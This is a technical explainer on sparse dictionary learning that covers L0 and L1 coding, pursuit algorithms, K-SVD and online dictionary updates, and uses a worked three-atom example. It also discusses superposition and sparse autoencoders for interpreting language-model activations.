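# Sparse dictionary learning and its rivals for interpreting neural networks

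## Background: data as sums of a few components

Sparse dictionary learning approximates each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few components from a shared set, which it learns from the same data. Neuroscientists and engineers developed it from the mid-1990s, mostly for images and sound. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it widely to the internal activity of artificial neural networks, especially language models, hoping to find components that a person can recognise.

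### The model

In symbols, the approximation is $x \approx Dz$, where $x$ is one item, written as a list of $d$ numbers. The matrix $D$ is called the dictionary, and its columns, called atoms, are the available components. The list $z$ holds one weight per atom and is called a sparse code because nearly all the weights are zero.

Suppose a canteen till prints only eight nutritional totals for each lunch tray, such as energy, fat, sugar and salt. The kitchen offers two hundred dishes. A tray's totals are the sum of its dishes' nutritional labels, each multiplied by the portion size. Each dish is an atom, the menu is the dictionary, and the list of portions is the code, which is sparse because hardly anyone takes more than three or four dishes. Portions cannot be negative, although weights in the general model can be. The menu is overcomplete because it has more dishes than each label has numbers.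 Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, use "overcomplete" in this sense, for a code with more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

Sparse coding is the problem of working out what was on one tray, given the menu and the tray's totals. Dictionary learning is harder because the analyst has never seen the menu and must work out both the dishes and what was on each tray from the totals of a few hundred thousand trays.

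Even if we know the menu, eight totals cannot determine two hundred unknown portions, because infinitely many combinations fit. We choose among them by sparsity. For example, suppose each label has just two numbers and there are three atoms, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The item $(3, 4)$ is three of the first atom plus four of the second. It is also five of the third, or a mixture of all three with weights 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The L0 measure, which counts non-zero weights, gives these codes 2, 1 and 3, so the code with a single atom is the sparsest. The L1 measure, which adds up the absolute weights, gives 7, 5 and 6, so the same code has the lowest value. L1 is far easier to minimise, but minimising it does not always give the same code as minimising L0.

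To learn the dictionary as well, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, minimise a total over all $n$ items, which in the L1 case is

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - Dz_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\right),$$

with no atom longer than one. The left-hand term is the error of the approximation, the right-hand term charges for weights, and the number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The limit on length closes a loophole: without it an algorithm could double every atom and halve every weight, again and again, and the penalty would shrink while the sums stayed the same. A typical problem in image processing has patches of 10 by 10 pixels, so $d = 100$, with 256 atoms and more than 100,000 patches to learn from.

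### Two familiar neighbours

The k-means algorithm sorts items into clusters and describes each item by the centre of its cluster. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) treats this as an extreme sparse representation, in which each item uses one atom with a weight of one. In the canteen, k-means would produce a list of typical lunches, which works poorly if people combine dishes freely. Ten soups, ten main courses and ten desserts make a thousand possible lunches, so k-means needs a thousand centres, while a dictionary needs only thirty atoms, one for each dish.

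Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It minimises the same reconstruction error as dictionary learning, but requires perpendicular components instead of sparsity. There can therefore be at most $d$ components, and practically every item uses all of them. In the canteen example, there would be at most eight. The first would probably be the overall size of the meal and the second a contrast such as sweet against savoury, and none would correspond to a single dish.

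PCA is ideal for compression, because no other set of $k$ directions reproduces the data with a smaller squared error, but it is a poor guide to what the data consist of. When Mairal and colleagues computed the principal components of 400,000 patches from natural photographs, they got wave patterns. These arise because patches have much the same statistics wherever in a picture they come from, and a single hand-drawn picture of a tiger yielded similar waves. Olshausen and Field (1996) had already found that PCA on image patches fails to give a full set of patterns like those that drive simple cells, the neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle.

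### What there is to read in a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit that produces one number in a layer's output is a neuron, and the layer's whole list of outputs for one input is an activation. Interpretability researchers apply dictionary learning to these activations, so each activation is an item $x$.

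The transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Every layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

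$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running total $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the initial vectors for the tokens plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have added since. So it is already a sum, but a sum of the outputs of large pieces of machinery, and each of those outputs may carry many things at once.

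There is little reason to expect that the residual stream can be interpreted one coordinate at a time. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically with completely different coordinates. Inside an MLP, individual axes have a special status because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The paper reports that neurons matching a single property seem to be rare in large language models. Some neurons appear to match one property when an investigator checks the inputs that activate them most, but respond more weakly to other things as well.

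### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, a natural replacement is a direction in the space of activations, which may run across many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features, the components the network itself uses, correspond to such directions. How far an activation extends along a direction gives the strength of that feature, and when several features are present their vectors add:

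$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on input $x$. The claim covers only the step from features to activations. How the network computes a feature from its input may be as non-linear as one likes.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has good support. For example, researchers have many times changed a model's behaviour by adding a single vector to its activations. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

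Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is present, others look slightly present too.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks on artificial data. In the simplest case, the input was five features of unequal importance. Each was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the five numbers into two, $h = Wx$, and then reconstructed them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the directions the network assigns to the features. When the features were never zero, the trained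 network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Two features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$. If only the positive one is present, at strength 1, then $h = 1$ and the raw outputs are 1 and $-1$. The ReLU turns the $-1$ into 0, so both values are recovered exactly. If both features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the information is lost. But if each appears independently one time in ten, they appear together only one time in a hundred, so the network gains an extra feature in exchange for an occasional loss. In a pentagon of unit vectors, neighbours overlap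 by about 0.31, and a negative $b$ can push such small false signals below zero, where the ReLU sets them to 0. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, draws the corollary that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while common or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. The evidence from real networks is at best suggestive. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and deeper layers plausibly detect rarer features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy-model results would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without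 it.

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a set larger than the number of dimensions. This is $x \approx Dz$ with feature directions as atoms, so Elhage and colleagues describe finding the features as a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem. PCA cannot solve it because it never returns more directions than there are dimensions, and k-means cannot because several features are active at once. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features is weak evidence for superposition.

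Networks are also harder to decompose than photographs. Elhage and colleagues expected data matrices of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and dictionaries perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer they describe. Nobody knows how many features there are or what they should look like, so a learned dictionary can't be checked against a known correct one.

### From 1996 to the present

Before the mid-1990s, signal processing relied on hand-designed dictionaries, such as wavelets. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned a dictionary from natural images to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2006 the K-SVD algorithm extended k-means to represent each item with several atoms, and learned dictionaries spread through image restoration and computer vision.

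The toy models of 2022 gave interpretability researchers a reason to take up the technique. In 2023 they began using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn both a dictionary of activations and a fast way to compute the codes. By mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning the most popular family of unsupervised methods for decomposing networks, but listed many defects, including large reconstruction errors, high cost and results that depend on the training data. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites further work from 2025 and 2026 suggesting that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

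### Four different jobs

These disputes are hard to judge partly because people interpret networks for different purposes. Some want to detect a known concept, for example to flag every prompt that asks for something harmful. Others want to change behaviour, for example to make a model refuse such prompts more often. A third group wants to locate a computation, such as the layer that supplies "Paris" when the text calls for the capital of France. A fourth wants to discover things in the network that nobody had thought to look for.

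Detecting, changing and locating all start from something the investigator can already name. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to predict a property. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Causal tracing runs the model on a damaged input and restores selected activations to see which of them bring back the right answer. Sharkey and colleagues write that work starting from a concept "identifies network components for given roles", while work that starts by taking the network apart "identifies the roles of network components". Dictionary learning is of the second kind, as are PCA, non-negative matrix factorisation (which builds data by adding parts, never subtracting them) and the reading of single neurons. Having a language model describe an activation in words also suits open-ended questions, because the investigator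 need not supply a list of concepts.

Most of the methods that people compare with sparse autoencoders were therefore built for another job, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which job is tested. A probe learns from labels, which an autoencoder does not have. If the probe detects a labelled concept better, that is a good reason to use probes for detection, but it does not show whether either method would have found a concept that nobody had labelled. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that finding and causally confirming a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces. A large dictionary may also lack the concept someone needs. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent (a unit of the autoencoder, with its own atom) for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders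 trained on chat-formatted text did.

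## Computing a sparse code and learning a dictionary

Dictionary learning algorithms alternate between computing sparse codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the atoms with the codes fixed. Anyone who already has a dictionary needs only the first step, but even that is too hard to do exactly at realistic sizes.

### The L0 problem

Take a dictionary $D$ with $m$ atoms of length one, and an item $x$. The L0 problem asks for the best approximation that uses at most $k$ atoms:

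$$\min_z \lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z\rVert_0 \le k.$$

A variant sets a maximum error and minimizes the number of atoms. If we knew which $k$ atoms to use, ordinary least squares would give their weights. But there are about 280 million billion ways to choose 10 atoms from 256, so checking them all for every image patch is infeasible.

The L0 problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Such a method would also solve a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. One such puzzle is to choose ten teams from a long list of three-person teams so that each of thirty people is included exactly once. To turn this into an L0 problem, we write each team as an atom with thirty entries, 1 for its members and 0 for everybody else, and let $x$ be a list of thirty ones. (Scaling the atoms to length one changes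 only the weights.) Each atom covers three entries, so ten atoms can reproduce $x$ only if no two of them overlap. Finding a perfect ten-atom code is therefore the same as finding the ten teams. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many particular L0 problems are easy.

The three atoms from the canteen example are simple enough that a reader can work through every method by hand. We call $(1, 0)$ the east atom, $(0, 1)$ the north atom and $(0.6, 0.8)$ the slanted atom, and we list the weights of a code in that order. The item $(1.2, 1.6)$ is twice the slanted atom, so its sparsest code is $(0, 0, 2)$.

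Now suppose that some process adds one unit of the east atom to one unit of the north atom and produces $(1, 1)$. The true code is $(1, 1, 0)$, but every code of the form

$$z = (1 - 0.6t,\ \ 1 - 0.8t,\ \ t)$$

also reproduces the item perfectly. No single atom does, and three of these codes use two atoms: $(1, 1, 0)$, $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ and roughly $(0, -0.33, 1.67)$. So even a perfect L0 solver would face a three-way tie. Guarantees of finding the true code exist only when the atoms in use are few and overlap little, and here the slanted atom overlaps heavily with both of the others.

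### Greedy pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, builds the code one atom at a time. It keeps a residual $r$, the part of the item that the code does not yet explain, and starts with $r = x$ and all weights at zero. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with $r$, and select the atom $d_j$ for which it is largest in absolute value.
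2. Add that inner product, $d_j^\top r$, to the weight $z_j$.
3. Subtract $(d_j^\top r)\,d_j$ from $r$.

The algorithm stops after a set number of atoms or when the residual is small enough. For the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, the inner products with the three atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the algorithm gives the slanted atom a weight of 2, which leaves a residual of zero.

On $(1, 1)$ the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4. Matching pursuit again selects the slanted atom, with a weight of 1.4, which leaves a residual of $(0.16, -0.12)$. It then adds 0.16 of the east atom and finally $-0.12$ of the north atom. The fit is perfect, but it uses three atoms, one with a negative weight, for an item made from two.

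Matching pursuit has this trouble partly because it changes an atom's weight only when it selects that atom again. This can also make it slow, because it may select the same atom many times. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects atoms by the same rule but, after each selection, refits the weights of all the atoms selected so far by least squares. This leaves the residual perpendicular to all of them, so the algorithm never needs to select an atom twice. On $(1, 1)$, it selects the slanted atom and then the east atom, as matching pursuit does, but the refit changes their weights to 1.25 and 0.25. The fit is then perfect, so the algorithm stops with the code $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$.

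That code is as sparse as the true one but wrong. The slanted atom has the largest inner product with the item because it points between the two atoms that make up the item, and once selected it stays in the code. In their 2014 survey, Mairal and colleagues prefer a variant that tries every remaining atom, refits each time, and keeps the atom that leaves the smallest residual. They found that it gives slightly better approximations in practice. It would not help here, because it also selects the slanted atom first, and adding either of the other two then fits the item perfectly.

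### The L1 route

The alternative to a greedy search is to replace L0 with L1. This makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global one and an algorithm can't get stuck at a bad solution. Basis pursuit minimises $\lVert z\rVert_1$ among all codes that reproduce $x$. Allowing some error makes more sense if the data are noisy, and the lasso does this by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. This is the dictionary-learning objective from the background section for a single item, with the dictionary held fixed.

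Other methods use penalties between L0 and L1. Aharon and colleagues explain that these penalties approximate the true count of atoms more closely than L1 does, but bring back local minima.

For $(1, 1)$ we can solve basis pursuit by checking the family of perfect codes above. The L1 norm is 2 at $t = 0$, where the code is the true one. It falls steadily to 1.5 at $t = 1.25$ and then rises again. Basis pursuit therefore returns $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$, the same wrong code as orthogonal matching pursuit, even though it compares all the atoms jointly instead of committing to one early. This time the L1 penalty causes the error. One unit of the slanted atom replaces 0.6 units of the east atom and 0.8 units of the north atom, so it adds 1 to the L1 norm while removing 1.4.

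Changing $\lambda$ would not recover the true code either. We can check this with homotopy methods such as LARS, which follow the lasso solution as $\lambda$ falls from a high value, where all the weights are zero. Each weight changes linearly between certain critical values of $\lambda$, so the algorithm can jump from one critical value to the next. For $(1, 1)$, the slanted atom enters at $\lambda = 1.4$ and the east atom at $\lambda = 0.4$. Their weights then change linearly to 1.25 and 0.25 as $\lambda$ reaches zero, and the north atom never enters.

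| Code for $(1, 1)$ | East | North | Slanted | L0 | L1 | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.16 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| Matching pursuit, three steps | 0.16 | −0.12 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Basis pursuit | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.19 | 0 | 1.19 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.11 |

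The last row also shows that the L1 penalty makes the weights too small. On $(1.2, 1.6)$, the lasso with $\lambda = 0.1$ selects the right atom but gives it a weight of 1.9 instead of 2. A common remedy is to keep the atoms the lasso selects and refit their weights by least squares.

### Soft thresholding

To see why an L1 penalty produces exact zeros, take a single number $v$ and choose $z$ to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. The answer is to move $v$ towards zero by $\lambda$, and to stop at zero if $v$ gets there:

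$$S_\lambda(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\,\max(|v| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

This function is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it turns 2 into 1.5 and 0.3 into 0. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}z^2$, would instead divide $v$ by $1 + \lambda$, which shrinks every nonzero number without making it zero.

If the atoms were all perpendicular, soft thresholding the inner products $D^\top x$ would solve the lasso in one step. Overlapping atoms need many steps, because changing one weight changes what is left for the others to explain. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats

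$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\bigl(z + \eta D^\top(x - Dz)\bigr).$$

The expression in the brackets moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to the inner product of its atom with the residual. The threshold then pulls every weight back towards zero. The step size $\eta$ must be smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. That eigenvalue is 2 for the three atoms, so $\eta$ must be below 0.5, and $\eta = 0.4$ is safe.

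With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first iteration on $(1, 1)$ turns the inner products 1, 1 and 1.4 into weights of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.52, so all three atoms are active. Within a few more iterations the approximation is nearly as good as it will get, but the north atom still has a weight of about 0.4. That weight then falls by only 0.0064 per iteration and reaches zero on the 64th. The algorithm finds a good fit quickly and spends most of its iterations selecting which of the overlapping atoms to use.

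FISTA speeds up ISTA by adding momentum to the updates. After $t$ iterations, the gap between its objective and the minimum shrinks like $1/t^2$, against $1/t$ for ISTA. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, write that FISTA may still need several dozen iterations, and that coordinate descent does consistently better with considerably fewer operations if it always changes the weight that has furthest to move. But the best solver depends on how correlated the atoms are. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, found that simple coordinate methods became much slower on learned dictionaries, whose atoms are usually highly correlated, so they used LARS instead.

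The L0 problem has a similar method, called iterative hard thresholding. It takes the same gradient step, then keeps the $k$ largest weights unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

### Training an encoder to predict the code

All these methods start from scratch on every item. If there are millions of items from the same source, it can pay to train a network that predicts their codes. Gregor and LeCun began by rewriting the ISTA step as

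$$z \leftarrow S_\theta(Wx + Mz), \qquad W = \eta D^\top, \qquad M = I - \eta D^\top D.$$

The matrix $M$ sets how strongly the atoms compete. In the example, its entry linking the slanted and north atoms is $-0.32$, so each unit of weight on the slanted atom lowers the north atom's next value by 0.32.

Their learned version, LISTA, runs this step a fixed number of times, perhaps three, and trains $W$, $M$ and the thresholds $\theta$. A slow solver first computes the optimal code for each training item. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and optimal codes. For an item such as $(1, 1)$, training can strengthen the competition so that the north atom switches off after a few steps instead of 64. Gregor and LeCun also built an encoder based on coordinate descent, which matched the original algorithm's approximation error with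 a tenth of the computation.

A trained encoder can improve on ISTA and FISTA, even though they are already optimal within a broad class of general-purpose methods. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that those methods ignore the structure of the particular problem and the distribution of the inputs, both of which a trained encoder can exploit. However, the encoder is reliable only on inputs like those it was trained on, and running it for more steps than in training may not bring it closer to the optimal code. It also learns to reproduce errors in the codes it is trained on. For example, if the solver returns $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ for $(1, 1)$, a perfectly trained encoder will return the same code.

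Gregor and LeCun also explain a weakness of a simpler encoder that applies a matrix and a threshold just once, $z = S_\theta(Wx)$. Each weight in $z$ depends on the item but not on the other weights, so if two atoms are similar edges, an image of one will activate both. In their terms, the encoder cannot "explain away" one atom with the other.

No choice of $W$ avoids the problem with these three atoms. The encoder computes the slanted atom's weight from the inner product of $x$ with one row of $W$. For the encoder to detect the slanted atom, that row must have a positive inner product with $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is 0.6 of the east atom plus 0.8 of the north atom. The row must therefore have a positive inner product with at least one of those two atoms, and a strong enough item made from that atom alone will also give the slanted atom a nonzero weight. The usual sparse autoencoder has this kind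 of one-step encoder.

### Learning the atoms

Once we can compute codes, we can also learn the dictionary. If the columns of $X$ are the $n$ items and the columns of $Z$ are their codes, we want $D$ and $Z$ such that $X \approx DZ$. With an L1 penalty, the problem is convex in $D$ when $Z$ is fixed and convex in $Z$ when $D$ is fixed, but not convex in both together. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Here, swapping two atoms in a best solution, along with their weights, gives another best solution, but the average of the two contains the same blended atom twice and usually fits badly.

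The standard approach is therefore to alternate between computing the codes and improving the atoms. The methods differ mainly in how they improve the atoms. For example, take four items, $(2, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(3, 4)$, and allow one atom per item. Suppose the current dictionary has the correct east and north atoms but has $(0.8, 0.6)$ in place of the slanted atom. Matching pursuit assigns $(2, 0)$ to the east atom and $(0, 3)$ to the north atom. It assigns the other two items to the misplaced atom, with weights of 1.92 and 4.8.

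**Olshausen and Field's rule** takes a small gradient step with the codes fixed:

$$D \leftarrow D + \eta \sum_i (x_i - Dz_i)\,z_i^\top.$$

Each item adds a little of its residual to every atom it uses, in proportion to the atom's weight. The algorithm then rescales the atoms to keep them from growing without limit. With $\eta = 0.01$, the misplaced atom moves from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to about $(0.75, 0.66)$, and it will take many more steps to reach $(0.6, 0.8)$.

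**The method of optimal directions**, which Engan and colleagues proposed in 1999, jumps straight to the best dictionary for the current codes:

$$D = XZ^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}.$$

As Aharon and colleagues note, Olshausen and Field's rule would reach the same dictionary if it took enough small steps with the codes held fixed. In the example, the formula gives $(0.625, 0.833)$ for the misplaced atom, which becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ when scaled to length one. This scaling is harmless under an L0 constraint, because we can rescale the weights to compensate without changing how many are nonzero. Rescaling the weights does change an L1 penalty, so for L1 Mairal and colleagues advise against this update and recommend one that enforces the limit on the atoms' length throughout. The formula also requires inverting an $m \times m$ matrix, which takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries and is impossible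 if some atom is unused.

**K-SVD** updates one atom at a time, together with its weights. For atom $j$:

1. Find the set $\Omega$ of items that use the atom, and ignore the rest.
2. For those items, subtract the contributions of all the *other* atoms. What remains is a matrix $E$, the part that atom $j$ has to explain.
3. Find the direction $d$ and the list of weights $\beta$ that minimise $\lVert E - d\beta^\top\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

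The product $d\beta^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of $d$. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best such fit directly, and the algorithm gets its name from doing this for each of $K$ atoms. Without the restriction to $\Omega$, nearly every item would get a non-zero weight on the atom and the codes would no longer be sparse.

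In the example, $\Omega$ contains $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(3, 4)$, and no other atom contributes to them. Their best rank-one fit is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with weights of 2 and 5, so a single update corrects the whole dictionary. The method of optimal directions did as well here because the two items lie exactly on one line. With noisier data, K-SVD has the advantage of also correcting the weights relative to each other and of updating each atom using the atoms updated before it.

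None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best dictionary. According to Mairal and colleagues, one can usually prove at most that a method converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. Some methods lack even that guarantee.

### Learning from a stream

The method of optimal directions and K-SVD go through the whole dataset for every update of the dictionary, which is wasteful with a million image patches. The online method that Mairal and colleagues published in 2009 updates the dictionary after each item, or after a small batch. It codes the new item $x$ with LARS and adds the result to two running totals:

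$$A \leftarrow A + zz^\top, \qquad B \leftarrow B + xz^\top.$$

With $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the $j$-th columns of $A$ and $B$, and $A_{jj}$ for the $j$-th entry on the diagonal of $A$, it then updates each atom in turn:

$$u_j = \frac{b_j - Da_j}{A_{jj}} + d_j, \qquad d_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(\lVert u_j\rVert_2,\ 1)}.$$

The totals contain all the information about past items that the update needs, so the algorithm can discard the items. Memory use depends on the size of the dictionary, not the amount of data. The algorithm also has no step size to tune, because each update finds the best position for one atom given the others.

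The algorithm's weakness is that its totals keep old codes computed with earlier, worse dictionaries. Recomputing those codes could only lower the loss, so the algorithm minimises an overestimate of the true loss. Mairal and colleagues proved that if the data are bounded and the codes are unique, the overestimate converges to the true loss and the algorithm approaches a stationary point. In practice, on large datasets, they also give old items less weight.

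They tested the method on a million training patches from photographs, with dictionaries of 256, 512 and 1,024 atoms. At every dataset size and level of precision, it was faster, often by a wide margin, than a version that went through all the data for each update. Stochastic gradient descent, a close relative of Olshausen and Field's rule, did about as well, but only with a carefully tuned step size. Batches of 512 patches worked best, and single patches were clearly worse.

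In the experiments, runs from different starting points also reached almost the same objective value, and the differences were insignificant after ten seconds of computation. But two quite different dictionaries can have the same objective value, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to interpret the atoms, though hardly at all for image restoration.

### The older algorithms at the scale of language models

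Most work on language models uses sparse autoencoders, partly because the older algorithms are slow. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) describes K-SVD and the method of optimal directions as often too computationally demanding for this purpose. To compress the vectors that a model's attention modules store for earlier tokens, the paper computes the codes with a fixed procedure, as in the older methods, but trains the dictionary by gradient descent, as in an autoencoder.

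According to *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), earlier implementations of K-SVD handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of items. Their version handles thousands of dimensions and millions of items, and cuts the running time from weeks to minutes. To speed up matching pursuit, they compute in advance the inner products of the atoms with each other and with all the items, so each step needs only a search for the largest number and one vector addition. They also update many atoms at once on separate processors, which departs slightly from the original algorithm but did little harm to its progress.

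Valentin and colleagues applied the method to activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and from two image models. On the language models, it was competitive with sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a collection of tests for such dictionaries. They conclude that sparse autoencoders find strong solutions despite their simple encoders. This is fair for the quantities the tests measure, and it makes poor optimisation a less likely explanation for disappointing results. But the comparison doesn't show that either method finds the network's own features, because both use the same model of the data and could share its errors, as happens in the three-atom example, where a greedy search and a convex optimisation give the same wrong answer, $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$.

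### Choosing the settings

An analyst has to choose the number of atoms, the sparsity and the starting dictionary. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to all three choices. More atoms or denser codes nearly always lower it, and a dictionary that stores every training item as its own atom reconstructs the training data perfectly without capturing any structure in it.

**The number of atoms.** In the experiments of Mairal and colleagues, the dictionaries had between 1.2 and 4 times as many atoms as the data had dimensions. If there are too few atoms, some must represent several components at once. Excess atoms go unused or become near-copies of others. Large dictionaries also need much more data. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result, for a simplified model with random weights and noise, in which the minimum number of data items grows with the square of the number of atoms, so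 doubling the dictionary would require four times the data, or more if the noise is strong.

L0 methods take the sparsity $k$ directly, while L1 methods take $\lambda$, and no formula converts one into the other. Mairal and colleagues used the rule $\lambda = 1.2/\sqrt{d}$ for their three image datasets. It produced codes with about 10 non-zero weights on one and about 40 on the other two. The practical approach is to try a value of $\lambda$, count the non-zero weights and adjust.

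If the codes are too dense, the data can't determine the atoms. In two dimensions with $k = 2$, any two non-parallel atoms reproduce every possible item perfectly, so all such dictionaries fit equally well. Codes that are too sparse, on the other hand, merge components. If $k = 1$ and many items are equal mixtures of east and north, the best atom for those items points northeast, at $(0.71, 0.71)$.

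Dictionary learning can merge components even with the right sparsity, and no setting can separate components that never vary independently. If everyone in the canteen who takes fish also takes chips, in the same proportion, a single "fish and chips" atom gives a lower L1 penalty than separate atoms for fish and chips. In the two-dimensional example, an atom at $(0.71, 0.71)$ lowers the L1 penalty for $(1, 1)$ from 2 to 1.41.

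Dictionary learning commonly starts from a random selection of training items or a standard dictionary such as wavelets. A bad start can leave the algorithm with a poor dictionary, as the four items from before show. Suppose K-SVD starts with the east and north atoms in place but with the third atom at $(0.6, -0.8)$, and again allows one atom per item. No item selects the third atom, because another atom always has a larger inner product. The north atom has to account for $(0, 3)$, $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(3, 4)$ together, so the update moves it to about $(0.49, 0.87)$, a blend of north and slanted. In the next round every item selects the same atom as before, so the algorithm is stuck with one unused atom and one that merges two components, even though three atoms were the right number.

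An unused atom cannot recover by itself, because every update rule depends on the items that use it. Mairal and colleagues say the usual remedy is to replace it with a randomly chosen training item. In the example, three of the four possible replacements lead K-SVD to the correct dictionary. The fourth, $(2, 0)$, creates a second copy of the east atom and leaves the merged component in place. Mairal and colleagues also suggest starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it gradually when the setting is very sparse. Keeping all atoms the same length also helps. Aharon and colleagues explain that short atoms need larger weights, which the penalty discourages, so they tend to be underused.

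An analyst can find unused atoms by counting how many items give each atom a non-zero weight, and duplicates by computing the inner products between atoms and looking for absolute values close to 1. Duplicates do not always mean that the dictionary is too large. Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD produces highly coherent dictionaries by default, and extended the algorithm partly for that reason. A merged component is the hardest fault to detect, because the atom can appear in a normal number of items, resemble no other atom and fit the data well. One clue is that it splits into two when the analyst adds atoms or allows more of them per item. A genuine component may also split into needless variants, so the analyst still has to check what each half responds to.

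## Uses on images, scans, genomes and brain recordings

A merged atom can fit the data as well as a genuine one, so showing that a method has found real components requires evidence other than the fit. Researchers who work on pictures, tumours or brains often have this evidence, for example a clean copy of a noisy photograph or a chemical known to damage DNA in a particular way.

### Natural images and the visual cortex

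Physiology provided the first external test of sparse dictionary learning. Neuroscientists had been recording for decades from simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which are selective for the position, angle and scale of an edge. In 1996, Olshausen and Field asked whether an algorithm would develop the same three properties just by coding photographs sparsely, without using any neural recordings.

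They filtered ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest so that broad areas of light and dark would not dominate the error, and took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from them. They learned 192 atoms with their gradient rule, which settled after about 400,000 patches. Apart from a few coarse patterns, the atoms were short edges at different positions, angles and scales. The remaining error was 10% of the variance in the images.

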